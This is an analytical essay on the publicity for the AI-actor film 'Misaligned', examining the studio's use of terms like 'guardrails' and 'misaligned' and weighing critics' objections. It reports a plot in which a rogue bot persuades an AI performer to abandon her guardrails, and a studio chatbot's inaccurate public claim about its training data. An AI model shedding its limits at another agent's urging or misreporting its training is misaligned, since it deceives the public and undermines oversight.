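Particle6 has promoted *Misaligned* through a press release, a few interviews and Norwood's website, and much of this material borrows words from AI safety. The meanings of these words vary between sources. In the release, "guardrails" control a fictional AI's behavior, while on the website they are rules that the studio wants governments and industries to adopt.

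### The phrases in the announcement

The release describes a coming-of-age story "infused with existential AI chaos". The phrase suggests a threat without committing the film to one, and it was easy to quote. *AI actor Tilly Norwood will debut in feature film Misaligned* (2026), in the Irish music magazine Hot Press, includes it, as does Engadget's *AI golem Tilly Norwood is reportedly 'starring' in a feature-length movie*, whose writer plainly dislikes the project.

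Van der Velden said that beneath the comedy the film is about "our very human fears around AI". The phrase describes how people feel and leaves open whether their fears are justified. It also covers both the fear of losing work to AI and the fear of losing control over it. The plot is mostly about losing control, but most of the backlash has been about work.

Her remark that "art will most definitely be imitating life" is ambiguous because Norwood is not a real person. She may have meant that real AI systems were dropping their guardrails, but OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face breach until two weeks later. She more probably meant that the film imitates Norwood's career, in which case a year of arguments about the character would serve as advance publicity for the film.

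The file name of the still in Stein's article includes the words "dark side", which are a label rather than a slogan. Particle6 also uses them on Norwood's website, in both the file name and the description for visitors who cannot see the picture, so the studio probably chose them. "Dark side" suggests a moral fall, as in *Star Wars*, but the research sense of "misaligned" does not.

### Guardrails as rules for people

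On the website, Particle6 has Norwood say that last year's message was "look what this can do" and this year's is "look what this needs". According to the text, AI needs guardrails, meaning "real rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure". In other words, companies should ask before they use people's work or copy their faces and voices, name the people who contributed, and tell audiences when something is AI. Particle6 also calls for regulation that keeps pace with the tools and for cooperation between countries and industries.

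People who work on AI policy often use "guardrails" this way. But these rules restrain people and companies, whereas the guardrails in the synopsis restrain an AI. None of the four rules would have stopped the rogue bot, which could still persuade Tilly to abandon her limits even if her makers trained her only on the work of performers who agreed, credited them all and labeled her clearly as AI. Safety testing or monitoring might help prevent that, but the website mentions neither.

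Norwood's chatbot has described limits in another way. Van der Velden invited broadcasters to interview it in September, and *AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood on why it isn’t paid* (Kismet, 2026), a scathing post on the gossip site Celebitchy, quotes from the NBC News interview. The chatbot acknowledged that brands might like a representative with no unwanted opinions. It said that its "fairly robust set of parameters" kept it well behaved, unlike some human performers, and that it could be considered "a bit safer". A language model composed this answer, so it isn't an official slogan, but the studio wrote the chatbot's personality and arranged the interviews.

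| Where | The limits | Whom they restrain | What they protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsis | Tilly's guardrails | An AI being | Not stated |
| Norwood's website | Rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure | People and companies that use AI | Performers, other creators and audiences |
| NBC interview | The chatbot's "parameters" | Norwood | An advertiser's reputation |

The studio calls for guardrails but is making a film in which dropping them leads to fame. This is not strictly a contradiction, since a director can support speed limits and still make a comedy about a getaway driver. Tilly's growing fame is most naturally read as a joke about the press and the public, who reward her for misbehaving.

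Tilly's shame fits the website better than the guardrails do. She is ashamed that she was built on the whole of humanity, and rules on consent and credit address roughly that problem. *Misaligned* could therefore be a warning consistent with the website if the script gives her shame as much weight as her celebrity.

Van der Velden also called for regulation when she spoke to Reuters in July. She said that people "just have to accept" that the tools were trained on everyone, and that what matters now is "a strong AI policy". She said her studio bars staff from uploading copyrighted content without consent and from putting copyrighted trademark references in prompts. These rules limit what the studio puts into the tools, but they don't cover the material other companies used to build the tools.

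The website's demand about likeness overlaps with what many actors want. According to Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government to take* (30 November 2026), well-known actors called for action against "malicious" AI deepfakes, which are fabricated pictures, videos or recordings of real people.

The publicity does contradict itself on disclosure. The chatbot told NBC that it "wasn't trained on real human performances". Van der Velden told NBC that she did not know what data had gone into the tools, but assumed it was "everything and anything of humankind", including her own work. Particle6 uses Norwood to call for disclosure, yet the chatbot gave the public an answer that its maker did not believe. The answer may have been one of the little lies that the prompt encourages, or an ordinary error by the language model. Either way, the studio could make a repeat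 less likely by adding an accurate answer to the prompt.

### Turning criticism into material

IBM remarked in its newsletter that self-reference "seems to be a pattern" with Norwood, and the film continues it. The clearest earlier example is "Take the Lead", a song Particle6 released on 10 March 2026, a few days before the Oscars. Popverse's *AI "actress" Tilly Norwood releases music video shaming actors for hating AI* (2026) quotes lyrics that urge actors to adopt AI or fall behind. Another verse is a complaint that people who talk about Norwood overlook "the human spark" behind the code, and it ends with the line "I'm just a tool, but I've got life."

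That line presents Norwood as both a tool, which nobody needs to fear, and something with life, which might deserve sympathy. The Popverse writer took the song as an attempt to shame actors. It could also be an invitation to them, though Oscars week was an odd time to issue one. The music critic Ted Gioia was just as hostile. In *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Drops a Video—and It's Cringe on Steroids*, Gioia (2026) found only the viewers' comments entertaining, including "At least Skynet was honest about trying to erase humanity." Skynet is the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, so at least one viewer had linked Norwood with stories about rogue AI four months before the studio announced one.

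On 1 April the studio announced that it would "deactivate" Norwood indefinitely because of the volume of criticism. This was an April Fool's joke aimed at the character's detractors, according to *Who killed Tilly Norwood?*, an issue of the AI video newsletter Generated Weekly.

The shop on Norwood's website sells both Tilly and Anti-Tilly merchandise. Hats cost £18 and mugs cost £22.50 in either version. In the stored copy of the page, the Tilly bucket hat was out of stock, while the Anti-Tilly one was available for £20. This is weak evidence of whether Tilly has more supporters or opponents, because the studio has not published how many hats it made or sold.

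Comedians often use hostility this way, and van der Velden was one. It has sometimes gone badly for her studio. Film Stories' *Tilly Norwood creators threaten to make AI feature film* describes an AI-generated executive in the 2025 sketch *AI Commissioner* who asks about consent in romantic scenes and answers, "We just ignored that." The sketch may have been mocking the executive, but the writer found it creepy. A year later the studio was campaigning for rules on consent for human performers, but not for Norwood.

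The Film Stories writer also doubts that the method will work for a feature. Annoying people is a good way to get comments on social media, but *Misaligned* will succeed only if they pay to see a film about a character who, in the writer's view, was designed to irritate them.

### Informing the industry and creating jobs

The studio's case for the film has little to do with AI safety. Van der Velden says in Televisual that she has always meant Norwood to show people in creative work how far AI has come, and that the production will help traditional filmmakers learn the new tools. Northeastern University calls the film "a feature-length demo", which seems about right, since the studio also sells its AI methods to others. The industry would learn more from the demo if the studio also published the hours, costs and failed attempts.

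Van der Velden also says that Norwood creates jobs. According to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*, her team had grown sixfold since she turned to AI, and the new staff included actors. She gave Reuters the same figure, but for the previous six months alone. If that growth produced the team of just over 30 in the July announcement, she had started with about five people and added about 25. These are real jobs, but the figures don't show how AI characters affect employment elsewhere.

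She argued more broadly in Sky News' *Tilly Norwood* (2025) that some productions never start because they cannot find the last 30 per cent of their budget, and that replacing some shots with AI can get them made. Suppose such a production would employ 100 people at full budget and 70 with AI. Each production rescued this way would add 70 jobs, but a fully funded production could make the same saving and employ 30 fewer people. If seven fully funded productions did so, they would cancel out the 210 jobs added by three rescued ones.

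Her argument therefore depends on how many productions of each kind use AI, and she has not given figures for either. *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* points to job losses beyond acting, because an AI performer needs no make-up or costume and the set needs less lighting and design.

### A stunt, a lost role or an experiment

Hot Press reported that the actor and filmmaker Luke Barnett wrote on X that "this is all a scam" and that the industry was not hiring Norwood. He was right that no outside producer is known to have cast the character in a feature. Van der Velden says that she has turned down every offer for traditional films, and that well-known Hollywood figures are learning to use AI with her studio but stay anonymous for fear of a backlash. That fear is plausible given the calls for a boycott in 2025, but the anonymity prevents outsiders from checking her account.

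There is no sign that anyone has lost money on *Misaligned*, so "scam", which normally means taking money by deception, goes further than the evidence. The Engadget writer made the more careful charge that Norwood is a "ragebait machine" and that Particle6 may only want to make announcements that attract headlines. The writer was "highly skeptical" that anyone would ever make the film, partly because the studio had named no human collaborators and had mostly made short marketing videos. *Would You Watch a Film Where the Lead Isn't Real?*, on the creative-work website 10and5, raises the same suspicion because the film has no director, human cast or release date.

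The technology gives some support to these doubts. Reuters reported in July that Particle6's tools could generate at most 30 seconds of video at a time, so a 90-minute film would need at least 180 clips. That is a lot of work but feasible, and van der Velden hoped to finish within twelve months. A film in early development often has no director or date, so their absence is weak evidence of a stunt. It will be stronger evidence if the film still has neither by next summer.

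The critic Richard Crouse objects for a different reason. In CP24's *Controversial AI ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role* (2026), he says he hates the idea of giving a non-human actor a role that "could have been played by a human". His complaint conflicts with Barnett's, because if the film is only an announcement, no human actor has lost a part in it. Crouse's objection matters only if Particle6 makes the film or the announcement encourages other producers to do something similar.

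Technology consultant Shelly Palmer thinks critics are confusing two disputes. In the blog post that ISPR excerpts, he accepts that the replacement of working actors is "a real fight", but argues that it is no reason to reject this film before anyone has made it. He thinks people should judge a film by watching it, and admits that *Misaligned* could be wonderful or garbage.

This is fair about the film's quality. But the union's complaint about training data would be the same however good the film is, so there is no need to wait for the premiere to consider it. People can also judge the publicity now, because it is already out. Palmer wrote "you cannot experiment by press release" about the film's opponents, but it applies equally to a studio that has so far released only an announcement and a still.

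### When a warning is also an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on a technology's hype and adds to it. The critic accepts the seller's exaggerated account of what the technology can do, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea with the writer Cory Doctorow's remarks about Meta. Doctorow mocks the company for selling investors a "mind-control ray", an advertising system that can supposedly make people buy anything. Critics who warn that Meta controls people's minds are repeating the company's own claim about its advertising.

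Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to sellers who predict that AI could ruin everyone. In *Tilly Norwood is a gen AI psyop*, published in the technology publication The Verge, Pulliam-Moore (2025) compared Norwood's promotion with such warnings. He argued that they make AI seem inevitable, when it results from decisions people are making, and that this wears down resistance to products that do not yet work as promised. He was writing about the claim that talent agents wanted Norwood, nine months before the studio used the language of AI danger to promote a film.

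The plot of *Misaligned* fits the criticism well. Its heroine is an AI performer so convincing that people find her terrifying and cannot stop watching her. This picture of Norwood is alarming but also very flattering, since the real character's early work drew complaints about stiff dialogue and odd mouth movements. The website adds urgency with an invitation to look at Norwood and "then look at what's coming".

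Other parts of the publicity are harder to read as exaggeration. The same passage on the website urges people to decide what AI should be "while it's still ours to decide", which is the opposite of calling it inevitable. Van der Velden also stresses that AI filmmaking takes a lot of human skill and time, which someone who only wanted to exaggerate the technology would have left out.

A warning can also be true even if it benefits the person giving it, as when a smoke alarm company warns about house fires. One way to judge a seller's sincerity is to ask how much the seller would lose if people acted on the warning. A disclosure rule would cost Particle6 almost nothing, because Norwood is famous for being AI. Strict rules on consent and credit could cost it a lot if they applied to the data used to train its tools. Van der Velden's advice to accept past training suggests that she has in mind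 rules that would cost the company less, though the website does not specify them.

Vinsel's main target was critics, and some of Norwood's critics have probably helped the studio, because describing the character as a mortal threat to acting supports its maker's claim that it can act. Barnett avoided this by telling people not to let the headlines scare them. Landymore's *New York Times Roasted for “Profiling” the “AI-Generated Actress” Tilly Northwood* reports that readers attacked the magazine's profile for a related reason, with one complaining that it was "giving oxygen" to the project. But ignoring Norwood is risky too, because producers might take silence for consent. Critics can avoid the problem by making precise complaints that don't depend on Norwood being any good, such as the one about training data.

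No alignment researcher appears to have commented publicly on the film, though the press could easily have missed a remark on one of the field's discussion forums. The people who discussed the title in print were a consultant, a newsletter writer and a philosopher. Researchers may see little to discuss in a comedy without a public script. Their silence does not show whether they approve of or object to the studio's use of their vocabulary.

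### What only an audience could show

The publicity shows which words the studio chose and how widely the press repeated them, but not how people understood them. Some people who read the synopsis may conclude that AI systems secretly want to be human, that guardrails are a kind of repression, or that AI safety is not a serious subject. Others may look up "misaligned" and learn what it means in AI safety.

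Nobody appears to have tested this, but researchers could show the synopsis to one group of people, the website's text to another and an unrelated film announcement to a third, then ask everyone what guardrails are and whether they would support laws on AI and likeness. If the first two groups gave very different answers, the double use of "guardrails" would be confusing people. If neither group differed from the third, the publicity would have done little to teach or mislead anyone.

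Online reactions are a poor measure of interest in the film because people with strong feelings are the most likely to post. The director Spyder Dobrofsky wrote on X that he did not think "anyone in the entire world" wanted to see *Misaligned*, but Palmer wrote the next day that he did. The Melbourne article leaves open whether audiences' bias against AI performers will fade, and suggests that younger viewers raised on streaming may care less whether an actor is real. Ticket sales or viewing figures would be a better measure, though they would also include people who came to laugh at the film.
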